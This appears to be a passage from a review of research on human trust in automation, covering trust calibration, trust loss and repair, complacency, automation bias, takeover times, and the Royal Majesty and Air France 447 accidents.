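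The evidence that explanations help people calibrate their trust is weaker still. Visual explanations improved calibration in one study, while explanations of individual predictions had no effect in another. In a third, explanations helped only when the system was unreliable. Showing people more of how a model works can make them worse at catching its mistakes, possibly because they have too much to take in.

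Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether exposing an AI system's limits would help people without medical training. They showed 418 British adults 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with the AI's score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it most. Beforehand, participants had one of five introductions:

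- no examples;
- examples of confident predictions;
- examples of unconfident predictions;
- one example of each;
- one of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion.

The choice of examples made little difference. The demonstration had some effect compared with no examples, but the evidence was inconsistent. Ventura and colleagues measured how far people's ratings of individual cases were from six benchmarks of the AI's performance, and the two groups differed significantly on three. A questionnaire about trust in the whole system showed no reliable effect after they adjusted for pre-existing differences.

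Ventura and colleagues concluded that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Participants saw one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variance in the distance between case ratings and benchmarks, while the introduction added about 3%. However, the AI was right more often in some sets than in others, so someone who rated every case at 70 would be close to the benchmark in one set and far from it in another, even if they had noticed nothing about the AI. The two influences look much more equal in the ratings themselves, where the set explained 6.4% of the variance and the introduction added 5.4%.

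Calibration also showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases. But only the researchers knew which predictions were correct, so the participants had little to learn from. In Guo and Yang's model, by contrast, trust changes because the person sees each success and failure.

These experiments suggest that information about limits works best when people can connect it to a situation they will recognise. Drivers who read "Reflections from a white truck may confuse the sensors" learn when to pay attention, whereas patients shown that small changes to an image can alter a prediction do not learn which predictions to doubt. Lee and See describe similar results from training air traffic controllers on how the reliability of a decision aid varied with the situation. None of the 96 papers that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed reported a field study, so it is unknown whether any of these benefits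 lasts outside the laboratory.

### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Some researchers think calibration has become too dominant a goal. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in thick fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, and it is. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool was accurate and the hiker trusted it, but this does not show the decision was good.

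Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for what decision theorists call small-world problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known. Reading a speed-limit sign is one. They object to applying it to large-world problems, in which people may not know all the options or even what they want. Three difficulties arise:

- There may be no correct answer against which to judge the machine.
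- The machine may change the user's goals, and so change the standard for judging its advice.
- Asking whether to accept a recommendation takes the question for granted. The hiker might have done better to wait for the fog to clear or turn back.

They would therefore like AI systems to help people clarify their goals and choose how to decide, not just recommend an option. They admit that such help would be hard to evaluate, because most people would hesitate to call the hiker's decision a success, no matter how sound the reasoning.

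The criticism applies more to how researchers measure trust than to Lee and See's concept of it. Lee and See define trust in relation to a person's goals, and the system's purpose is one of its three bases. A hiker who understood that the tool was only meant to find the shortest path would have had little reason to trust it with their safety in a storm. But an experiment that only counts how often people accept correct recommendations would score the hiker's choice as a success. In *Trusting Automation* (2023), Erin Chiou and John Lee go further, arguing that designers should support a continuing process of trusting, in which the automation responds to the person, instead of aiming for a calibrated level of trust.

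For small-world tasks, there is a good case for measuring reliance directly, because reliance, not trust, determines the result. Suppose the driver passes 100 speed-limit signs each in daylight, rain and snow. She follows the car throughout and gets 95 + 80 + 60, or 235, of the 300 right. If she read the signs herself only in snow, she would get 95 + 80 + 75, or 250. Her miscalibrated trust therefore leads her to get 15 more signs wrong, all of them in snow. She also trusts the car too little in daylight, which a trust questionnaire would count as a second error, but this does not affect her result because she follows the car anyway.

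However, we cannot tell why someone relies on a system just from the fact that they do. The driver may follow the car in snow because she overestimates it, or because the road takes all her attention. A warning about the car's accuracy in snow might help in the first case but not in the second, so a designer who wants to change her behaviour still needs to ask her how much she trusts the car.

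## How trust is lost and whether it can be repaired

A driver who sees her car misread a speed-limit sign will probably trust it less at the next one. Lee and Moray studied this kind of loss in 1992 with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which a pump sometimes delivered more or less than its setting. Operators rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 10, and Lee and Moray used the ratings to derive a "trust transfer function", an equation for how far trust falls after a fault and how fast it comes back.

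### Trust before and after a fault

Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, adapted the equation for fighter pilots and give its original values. Slightly rounded, it is:

T(t) = 0.57 × T(t − 1) − 0.74 × F(t) + 0.30 × F(t − 1) + 0.062 × P(t) − 0.013 × P(t − 1)

- T(t) is trust on trial t, and T(t − 1) is trust on the trial before.
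- F is the size of the fault, from 0 for none to 4 for a pump that is about 35% off its setting.
- P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible.

If the plant runs without faults at 80% performance, trust settles at 9.1. If a 35% pump fault then cuts performance to 60% on one trial, trust falls to 4.9. If everything works again on the next trial, trust returns to 8.2, then rises to 8.6 and 8.8 on the two after that. If the fault persists, trust falls to 4.0 on the second trial and eventually levels off at 2.7.

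The F(t − 1) term is positive because the operators recovered faster than the first term alone would predict, not because the last fault increased their trust. The first term alone would carry 57% of the drop in trust into the next trial.

Lee and Moray also tried including trials further back, but this did not improve the fit. The operators in the plant had been inexperienced, so Raeth and Reising suspected that experienced pilots would judge an aid on a longer record. They replaced the values from the previous trial with a weighted average over many trials. Their version predicts smaller losses of trust for experienced pilots, but this follows from how they built it, and they had not yet tested it with pilots.

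Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, object that nothing in Lee and Moray's equation explains why these influences should simply add up, and that it needs measures of faults and performance specific to one experiment. The equation describes well how people responded to one plant, but its numbers probably do not apply to a car.

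### Why failures weigh more than successes

Failures seem to affect people's trust more than successes do, whereas in the equation a ten-point gain in performance raises trust exactly as much as a ten-point loss lowers it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a fault-finding aid before it failed, and whether this was the first or second failure they had experienced. They found that failures had a stronger effect on trust than correct recommendations did. In a picture-recognition task with 75 people, a decision aid's failures also changed trust more than its successes did.

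Guo and Yang's model gives successes and failures separate weights, so they can affect trust by different amounts. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) set out to model the same asymmetry for supervisors who receive only intermittent updates from a machine.

Some of the asymmetry follows from probability theory and would appear even in someone with no prejudice against machines. In the Bayesian formula that Biswas and colleagues used, a belief changes in proportion to the gap between what happened and what the person expected. Someone who expects a machine to succeed 90% of the time is 0.1 away from a success and 0.9 away from a failure, so one failure should change their belief nine times as much as one success. For someone who expects 50%, the two should count equally. Researchers who find that failures affect trust in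 a reliable machine more than successes do can therefore call this a bias only after allowing for how surprising the failures were.

### Which failures cost most

Early failures should do the most immediate damage to trust, because people have had little good experience with the system. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) describes an experiment with a bathing robot that began making mistakes in the second of three sets of trials. Ratings of its reliability, technical competence and understandability fell when the mistakes began, then rose almost to their starting level even though the mistakes continued. The researchers could not say why, but people may have got used to the mistakes or decided they were harmless.

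Other evidence seems to show that late failures damage trust more. Sanchez (2006) found in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* that people trusted an aid less if its errors were recent. But this may depend on when researchers measure trust. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell measured it while people were still working with a robot, and found that an early drop in reliability reduced trust. This loss did not show up in a questionnaire given after the run. So an early failure can affect how someone uses a machine for a while but have little effect on the final ratings.

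Errors on tasks that people find easy also damage trust. In 2006 Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson asked people to detect targets with the help of an aid that missed easy targets for some of them and only difficult ones for others. People who had seen easy misses trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on the difficult targets, where they needed it, and they performed worse overall.

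When a human colleague makes mistakes on easy tasks, it is reasonable to doubt their work on harder ones. An accountant who gets simple sums wrong is unlikely to be good at tax law. But machines don't necessarily find the same things hard as people do, so an aid's mistake on a task people find easy may reveal little about how it performs on tasks they find hard.

People also lose trust in a machine when it makes errors they can't explain. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, showed students slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. The students at first considered their automated aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. However, this explanation increased trust and reliance even when they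 were unwarranted.

### An aid that gets better

Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada ran two online experiments to test whether trust lost through an automated aid's failures returns when the aid improves. Participants saw a pattern of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds and decided which colour covered more of it. The true split was 51 to 49. Before each image, the aid recommended an answer. Over 300 trials, in six blocks of 50, its accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for 53 people and fell from 100% to 50% for 45 others. Participants rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100 after every ten trials.

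Trust fell in both groups. With the worsening aid, it held up at first and then declined, as the researchers had expected. It declined steadily with the improving aid. Yet people's answers became more accurate as that aid did, so they were probably following it at least some of the time. In the second experiment, 49 people started with an aid that was right 70% of the time and reached 100% in the fourth block. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off.

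The researchers concluded that an aid should be about 70% reliable before people start to use it, but a single comparison is weak support for this. In the first block, people with the 70% aid trusted it less than people with the 50% aid did, the opposite of what we would expect if a bad start ruins trust. Participants also never learned which answers were right, and with a split of 51 to 49, they could hardly see for themselves whether the aid was improving.

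Two follow-ups with the same task gave different results. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), people answered first, then saw the aid's recommendation and decided whether to switch to it. Among the 80 people analysed, trust did not change significantly in either the group whose aid improved or the group whose aid got worse. People switched more often as the aid improved and less often as it got worse. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the two groups did diverge.

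In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told another 80 people the correct answer after every trial. Those who started with the accurate aid trusted it more throughout, and neither group's trust changed as the aid got better or worse.

The fall in trust in an improving aid has therefore not replicated. But in all three experiments with a group starting at 50%, that group did not gain trust as the aid improved. In the last of these experiments, people kept their original opinion through a final block of 50 trials in which they could see the aid was right every time.

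### False alarms and misses

A warning system can fail by sounding when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or by staying silent when something is (a miss). In the early 2000s, the researcher Joachim Meyer argued that these errors affect two separate behaviours. False alarms should reduce compliance, which means acting on an alarm when it sounds. Misses should reduce reliance, which in this narrower sense means not checking while the alarm is silent.

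Consider a detector for faults that occur in 1% of cases. It catches 95% of the faults and gives a false alarm in 5% of the sound cases. In 10,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| **Silence** | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are real, but when the system stays silent, it is correct in 9,405 of 9,410 cases. An operator can reasonably doubt the alarms while relying on the silence, and a single trust rating can't measure both.

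Designers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If this detector reacted only to stronger signs, it might catch 80% of the faults and give false alarms in 1% of the sound cases. About 45% of its alarms would then be real. It would give 396 fewer false alarms but miss 15 more faults, which would be an improvement for an office printer but dangerous in a nuclear reactor.

In 2007 Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested whether compliance and reliance are independent. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while monitoring a system with an automated aid to diagnose problems. An aid prone to misses seemed to affect only reliance, as Meyer's account predicts, but one prone to false alarms affected both behaviours and harmed overall performance more. One possible reason is that a false alarm interrupts people and immediately shows them that the aid was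 wrong, whereas they may never learn of a miss.

False alarms are not worse than misses on every measure. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* compared target-recognition systems that were equally reliable overall but had high or low rates of false alarms. Trust did not differ between them, and telling people the false alarm rate increased trust in both. Madhavan's group also found that misses and false alarms on easy targets had similar effects. The experiments are easier to reconcile if false alarms mainly change what people do, because responding to them takes time, and have less effect on what people think of the system.

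### When an aid is worse than none

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon pooled results from 20 studies of diagnostic aids and estimated that people do better without an aid when its reliability is below about 70%. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites their threshold as 70% to 75% and notes that people often keep using a flawed aid because it frees effort for other tasks.

The figure is an average over particular experiments, and the real threshold probably varies, partly with how well people perform alone. In Patton's ship experiment, people without the aid were right 26% of the time, so they would have gained by following an aid that was right only half the time. An expert who is right 95% of the time would lose by following an aid that is right 80% of the time, unless the aid happened to be right in the cases the expert got wrong.

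A single percentage also doesn't show how common the event is. The fault detector above is right in 95% of cases. Only 1% of cases involve a fault, so an alarm that never sounded would be right in 99%. It would be useless, even though its reliability would be far above 70%.

### From one component to the whole system

When one part of a system fails, people may lose trust in only that part or in everything connected with it. David Keller and Stephen Rice tested this in 2010 with a simulated flight task in which participants tracked a moving target while monitoring several gauges, each with its own automated aid. People who had one perfect aid and one unreliable aid treated the perfect one much like the unreliable one. Keller and Rice call this system-wide trust, because people seemed to form a single opinion of all the aids.

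Muir and Moray had found that distrust spread less widely in the pasteurisation plant. It passed from one function of a pump to another function of the same pump, but not to independent components. The two results may differ because of how the equipment looked to its users. A pump and a heater are clearly separate machines with separate effects on the product, while two aids that monitor similar gauges on one screen are easy to mistake for a single system.

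Whether it is a mistake for distrust to spread from one component to another depends on how the system is built. If two warning lights get their data from the same sensor, a fault in one is good evidence against the other. If they have nothing in common, an operator who distrusts both loses the help of a reliable one. Operators usually can't see which is the case, so designers who want them to judge components separately have to show which components are independent.

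### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

After a failure, a machine can regain trust by working well, as the pump did in Lee and Moray's plant. Researchers have also tried to speed this up with words. Most of their experiments use robots and borrow four strategies from research on how people repair trust in each other. For a robot that has delivered the wrong box, the messages might be:

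| Strategy | Message |
|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I brought the wrong box." |
| Denial | "I brought the box you asked for." |
| Explanation | "Glare on the label made me misread it." |
| Promise | "I will bring the right box next time." |

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises as ways for a robot to repair trust in an experiment published in 2023. Each participant worked with a robot that made three mistakes and used the same strategy after each one. After repeated mistakes, none of the strategies fully restored participants' view of the robot as trustworthy. Denials were consistently the least effective, and the other three worked about equally well.

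The best way for a robot to repair trust can depend on how people see it. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) reports that Esterwood and Robert found apologies more effective with people who thought the robot could have emotions, and explanations more effective with people who saw its actions as intentional.

Timing may also matter. Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize*, found that a delayed attempt to repair trust worked better than an early one, in line with previous results. This is possibly because the effect of an early message fades before the person next has to decide whether to follow the robot.

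*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment that measured how much trust recovered. Thirty people did two tasks based on construction work with a four-legged robot. In one, they built a small wall of foam bricks and sent the robot to fetch the bricks they lacked, and in the other they sent it to count the bricks left in storage. When the robot failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

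Trust fell sharply after a failure, and an apology restored 44% of the lost trust in a delivery task and 38% in a counting task. If trust had dropped from 80 to 50, a 44% recovery would bring it to about 63. Most of the recovery was on questions about interaction and communication, while ratings of the robot's competence recovered only partly.

These percentages probably overstate the effect of the apology. Each participant went through the whole sequence of success, failure and apology, so the before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the apology from that of time passing or of answering the same questions again. Those other effects could be large, since trust in the bathing robot rebounded almost completely while it went on making mistakes. To isolate the effect of an apology, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same failure followed by silence.

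### When trust should stay lost

Most of these experiments treat recovered trust as a success, but whether it is one depends on how reliable the machine is. Suppose that after a failure someone expects a robot to succeed 60% of the time, and an apology raises that expectation to 90%. If the robot actually succeeds 95% of the time, the apology reduces the error in that expectation from 35 percentage points to 5. If the robot succeeds only half the time, the apology increases the error from 10 points to 40.

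In Kalluri's simulation, workers in a scenario with an unreliable robot completed only 33.4% of their tasks but ended with the highest average trust of any scenario, 73.2. The scenario with the lowest trust, 38.2, had the highest productivity. Simulated workers follow the programmer's rules, so these results are not evidence about real workers. But they do show that plausible rules for losing and repairing trust can leave simulated workers trusting the wrong machines.

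Trust repair is easiest to justify when the message contains information that would be false if the machine were still unreliable. An explanation that glare causes errors tells people when to check the robot's work, provided that glare really is the cause. A promise to do better is worth believing if engineers have fixed the fault. A denial can be correct if the person asked for the wrong box. An apology alone is weaker grounds for trust, because a designer can program both reliable and unreliable robots to apologise. If both are equally likely to apologise, the apology is not evidence of which kind a person has.

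The experiment with the Fort Sill slides is therefore a warning to designers, because telling the students why errors might occur raised their trust in aids that did not deserve it. Knowing why an aid makes errors does little to help someone decide whether to rely on it unless they also have some idea of how often the errors happen.

The case for repairing trust is stronger when a machine has improved but its users have not revised their opinion of it, as in the Dalhousie experiments. Seeing the correct answers was not enough to change people's minds there. Telling them that the aid had changed, and by how much, might work better, but none of these experiments tried this.

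Trusting a machine too much is a harder mistake to discover than trusting it too little. In the pasteurisation plant, Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. If an apology restores trust in a faulty machine, operators may therefore stop making the checks that would have caught its next failure.

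## Watching an automated system and taking over when it fails

Checking a reliable machine rarely finds a mistake. If a packing machine mislabels one box in 1,000 and each label takes 10 seconds to check, a supervisor who reads every label spends almost three hours to find one mistake, while other work piles up.

Skipping the checks also feels safe. The line runs just as smoothly for a supervisor who reads no labels, and they may never hear about a box that went to the wrong address. People who do a job by hand can see the results of their actions and adjust, but people who watch a machine get almost no information about whether they are watching closely enough until a failure does obvious harm.

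### Complacency in the laboratory

Investigators had blamed accidents on complacency for years before anyone measured its effects. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured them in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, with 40 people and a simple flight simulator on a personal computer. In the main experiment, people did three jobs at once in four 30-minute sessions. They kept a drifting target centred and managed the fuel in a set of tanks, both by hand. Their third job was to supervise an automated routine that watched the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions, and to step in whenever it missed one.

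For some people, the automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, its detection rate alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. People with the alternating routine caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33% for people with a constant one. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

In another experiment, people only had to watch the gauges, and they detected the routine's failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability changed. The failures were therefore easy to see when people looked, and people with three jobs apparently attended to the two that needed their hands and left the gauges to the routine. An earlier simulation of air traffic control fits this explanation, because people who had to watch for conflicts between aircraft caught a computer aid's occasional failures about as well as they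 caught the same conflicts without an aid.

Parasuraman and colleagues compared steady reliability with changing reliability. Some people in the steady group used a routine that missed almost half of all malfunctions. The result suggests that people stop watching a machine whose reliability has been steady for a while, which is slightly different from showing that they watch a better machine less. Even the better routine missed one malfunction in eight, far more than any airline would accept, so the experiment provides little evidence about failures that happen once in a career.

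### How much checking is enough?

Neville Moray, who had run the pasteurisation experiments with Lee and with Muir, thought researchers were too quick to blame the operator. In 2000, he and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed failure does not prove complacency. An operator with several things to watch, even one who divides their attention perfectly, will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something fails. To show complacency, a researcher must first work out how often the operator should have checked, then show that they checked less often.

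A simple model shows how low the best rate of checking can be. Let each check cost c, let failures occur λ times an hour, and let an undetected failure do d units of harm an hour. If the operator checks every T hours, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the total cost per hour is:

c/T + λdT/2

This cost is lowest when:

T = √(2c/(λd))

Suppose each check means a loss of 1 unit, each hour of undetected failure means a loss of 50 units, and the machine fails once in 100 hours. Checking every two hours then minimises the total loss. If engineers improve the machine so that it fails once in 10,000 hours, the best interval becomes 20 hours. An operator who follows this schedule exactly will still take 10 hours on average to notice a failure, and an investigator who looks only at that failure may well call the delay complacency.

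The 1993 experiment partly answers the objection. The changing routine was about as reliable on average as the two constant ones taken together, yet people caught far more of its failures. But people arguably should watch a machine more closely when its reliability keeps changing, and nobody calculated how much more closely.

Incident reports give another reason not to assume that complacency is common. *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* (Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in a 1996 study of 143 aviation incidents, overreliance on automation accounted for only 2.77% of the errors in situation awareness. That figure may be too low, because pilots and controllers can only report overreliance that they recognise. The paper also describes flight simulator studies in which pilots who trusted the automation more monitored it less.

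Dietrich Manzey's laboratory in Berlin found a way to set a standard for checking an automated aid's diagnoses. Students supervised a simulated life-support system in which each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds. The researchers could therefore record which readings each student had checked and compare them with those needed to verify the diagnosis, usually two to four. This standard is stricter than Moray's because it includes every check needed for certainty, whether or not the check is worth the effort. But it distinguishes people who failed to look from people who looked and still got it wrong.

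### Automation bias

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied a related problem with aids that give alerts or advice. They introduced the term automation bias to describe people using an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. This leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid gave no alert, and commission errors, in which they follow the aid when it is wrong.

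In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which students did a simulated flight task with or without an aid that monitored the instruments. Students with the aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments contradicted it and the students knew those instruments were always right.

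Professional pilots also showed the bias. In an earlier simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and others, an automated message falsely reported an engine fire while the other engine instruments looked normal. All the pilots who got the message shut down the engine. Many later remembered seeing other signs of a fire, although there had been none.

These figures cover only cases where the aid failed, so they cannot show that people would be better off without it. If the students always responded to correct alerts, they would miss about 0.4% of events with an aid that caught 99% of them, compared with 3% without an aid. At the experiment's error rates, a person with an aid does better than a person alone only if the aid catches more than about 93% of events.

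A commission error can arise in at least three ways, which Manzey and colleagues distinguished in a second experiment with the life-support system:

- The person does not check the aid's diagnosis, or checks only part of it.
- The person finds information that contradicts the diagnosis and discounts it.
- The person opens the right reading but does not take in what it shows, which the researchers compare to looking without seeing.

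People seem to follow wrong diagnoses mainly because they don't check them enough. In two earlier studies from the same laboratory, 21% and 75% of participants followed an automated aid's wrong diagnosis. Most of these participants had generally accepted the aid's diagnoses without enough checking, and only a minority had made every necessary check before following the wrong one. Designing a clearer display of contradictory evidence will not help users who never open it.

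Complacency and automation bias overlap. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that attention plays a central role in each. In their integrated model, a person's attitudes, workload and the automation's past reliability affect how much attention the person gives to checking. The lack of bad consequences then encourages the person to check even less, though a noticeable failure can reverse this.

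Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to stay aware of automation bias. It applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

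### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

At noon on 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The following evening it ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, and about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs how a whole crew missed one failure. (The miles are nautical miles.)

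About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, as it was designed to do. It then estimated the ship's position from the last known position, the compass heading and the speed, without correcting for wind or current. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates.

The unit signalled the change with a one-second chirp, like a wristwatch's, and then continuously displayed SOL, for an invalid satellite solution, and DR, for dead reckoning. The letters were very small, on a screen about three inches high, and the unit was in the chart room behind the bridge console. It also had a connection for a loud external alarm, which the installer had not used.

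The two manufacturers had also made incompatible assumptions. Raytheon, which made the GPS unit, programmed it to mark its data as invalid in this mode. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a failed GPS to send either no position or one that never changed, so its autopilot did not check for that mark. The main display switched from satellite positions to estimates without any visible change.

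An east-north-easterly wind then pushed the ship slowly off its track. A drift of 17 miles over that time works out at about half a knot, on a ship that was moving at 14 knots or more. The crew had several ways to discover the error, but most of them depended on the GPS:

| Check | Why it did not reveal the error |
|---|---|
| An alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate | Both now came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed |
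| Officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour | They copied the position from the GPS |
| The master visited the bridge and compared the chart with the radar map | Both showed the GPS position |
| The chief officer looked for the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes | Another buoy, probably one marking a wreck, appeared on radar at about the expected time and place |
| An alarm warned of shallow water | Someone had left it at 0 metres, the setting for use in port, instead of the usual 3 metres |
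| Loran-C, a radio system with transmitters on land, gave an independent position | The officers treated it as a backup and did not compare it properly with the GPS |

Three checks offer little more protection than one if they share a source. If each check misses 1 error in 10 and the checks are independent, all three miss 1 in 1,000. If they all take their position from the same GPS unit, all three can miss the same 1 error in 10.

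The officers don't fit the usual picture of complacency very well, because they checked the position every hour. The company's rules required a check at least every 30 minutes, but even a check every five minutes would have found nothing if the officer had read the position from the GPS each time. The rules did not require officers to compare the GPS with Loran-C.

Automation bias better describes the last two hours. The NTSB wrote that the officers were "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display". The second officer, who took over at 8 p.m., never saw the next buoy, but when the master asked, he said he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, which turned out to be on Nantucket, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report and did nothing.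 His radar was set to a range of six miles, but at 12 miles it would have shown him the island.

The NTSB says the crew failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours, but that is the length of the whole voyage. The NTSB's own timings imply about 33 and a half hours from the loss of the signal. Investigators also knew where the ship really was when they judged each clue, whereas the officers had to weigh a few odd lights against a detailed map and three and a half years of reliable GPS. The NTSB blamed the officers, but its statement of probable cause also includes the design of the bridge system, the procedures for using it and the company's failure to train its officers. The second officer had learned the system in three weeks of working alongside colleagues, during which it probably rarely failed.

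Afterwards the NTSB called for bridge systems that compare several independent sources of position and for alarms that continue until someone turns them off. These measures would have addressed this failure, and they demand less of the officers than telling them to be more vigilant would. Telling them that might not work because, according to the autopilot's own manual, a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked perfectly.

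### Why noticing the failure is not enough

An operator who notices a failure still has to work out what is happening and respond. Endsley divides the out-of-the-loop performance problem, the difficulty of taking over from automation, into difficulty detecting that a system has failed and difficulty understanding its state.

In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, participants made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice. When the expert system failed, people who had relied on more automation took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness. They had noticed the individual facts about as well as people who worked by hand, but they understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people passively receiving an answer instead of actively working one out. A display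 that shows operators everything may therefore not prepare them to take over.

Researchers have studied takeovers most often in cars. In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of drivers who took back control from automation. Takeover time averaged about 2.7 seconds across all the experimental conditions. A car on a motorway at 120 kilometres an hour covers 90 metres in that time. Means for individual conditions ranged from less than a second to almost 20 seconds.

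Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they heard or felt an alert, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they had been holding a device or doing something else that required them to look away. Age had no consistent effect. In conditions where the average takeover time was long, times also varied widely, and some drivers took much longer than average. A designer who allows only the average time will give many drivers too little.

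These times measure only the start of a takeover, usually the first movement of the steering wheel or pedals. A driver can put their hands on the wheel in two seconds without yet knowing which lane is clear. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after they took over.

People who trust automation more do not always respond more slowly when it fails. In one study that Papadimitriou and colleagues reviewed, 69 people drove a simulated automated car, and those who trusted it more took longer to recover manual control in an emergency. But in a ship simulator, trust was unrelated to how quickly cadets recognised that the autopilot had failed, and the cadet with the most trust recognised it first.

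### Drivers who must keep watching

Many cars on sale are partly automated. They steer and control their speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The most direct evidence on how well drivers do this is *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 1,482 participants. It compares partly automated driving with manual driving, using 19 studies on real roads and 22 in simulators.

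Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as use a phone, when the automation was on. Their mental workload did not differ significantly. This conflicts with the drop in workload that Onnasch's team found in a meta-analysis, and may mean that supervising a car takes about as much effort as driving it. In a 40-minute simulated drive, people who had to watch for hazards that the automation might miss reported high workload and stress, and got worse at detecting the hazards over time.

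An average that shows no difference can also hide opposite effects. Among the studies that Vasta and Biondi included, some found higher workload with automation and others found lower workload. Researchers in these studies measured workload in many ways, including questionnaires, heart rate, brain activity and the time drivers took to respond to a light or a vibration, and these measures often give different results. Workload may also change during a drive. In one simulator study, response times with and without automation did not differ overall, but drivers with automation became slower after 40 minutes.

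Results on how much drivers looked away from the road also varied. In some studies, drivers using automation watched the road as much as manual drivers did. Looking away does not necessarily cause crashes, since drivers might choose quiet moments for it. But the takeover studies suggest it is risky if something unexpected happens, because drivers who are looking elsewhere take longer to respond.

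### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and four minutes and 23 seconds later the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, describes failures of detection, diagnosis and control that compounded one another.

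The two pilots in the cockpit noticed almost at once that the autopilot had disconnected and that they had lost reliable airspeed readings, but they were slow to notice the change in the aircraft's path. The pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. The other pilot noticed the climb late, and the correction that followed was too small.

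The pilots then failed to diagnose the problem. The airline had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but neither pilot called for it. As the aircraft slowed, it approached a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling fast, and he had not seen what led to it.

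A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, but the pilot at the controls mostly kept pulling it up. The stall warning made it harder to work out the right response. When the measured airspeed became very low, the computers treated the readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot did lower the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. A pilot who did not know why could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

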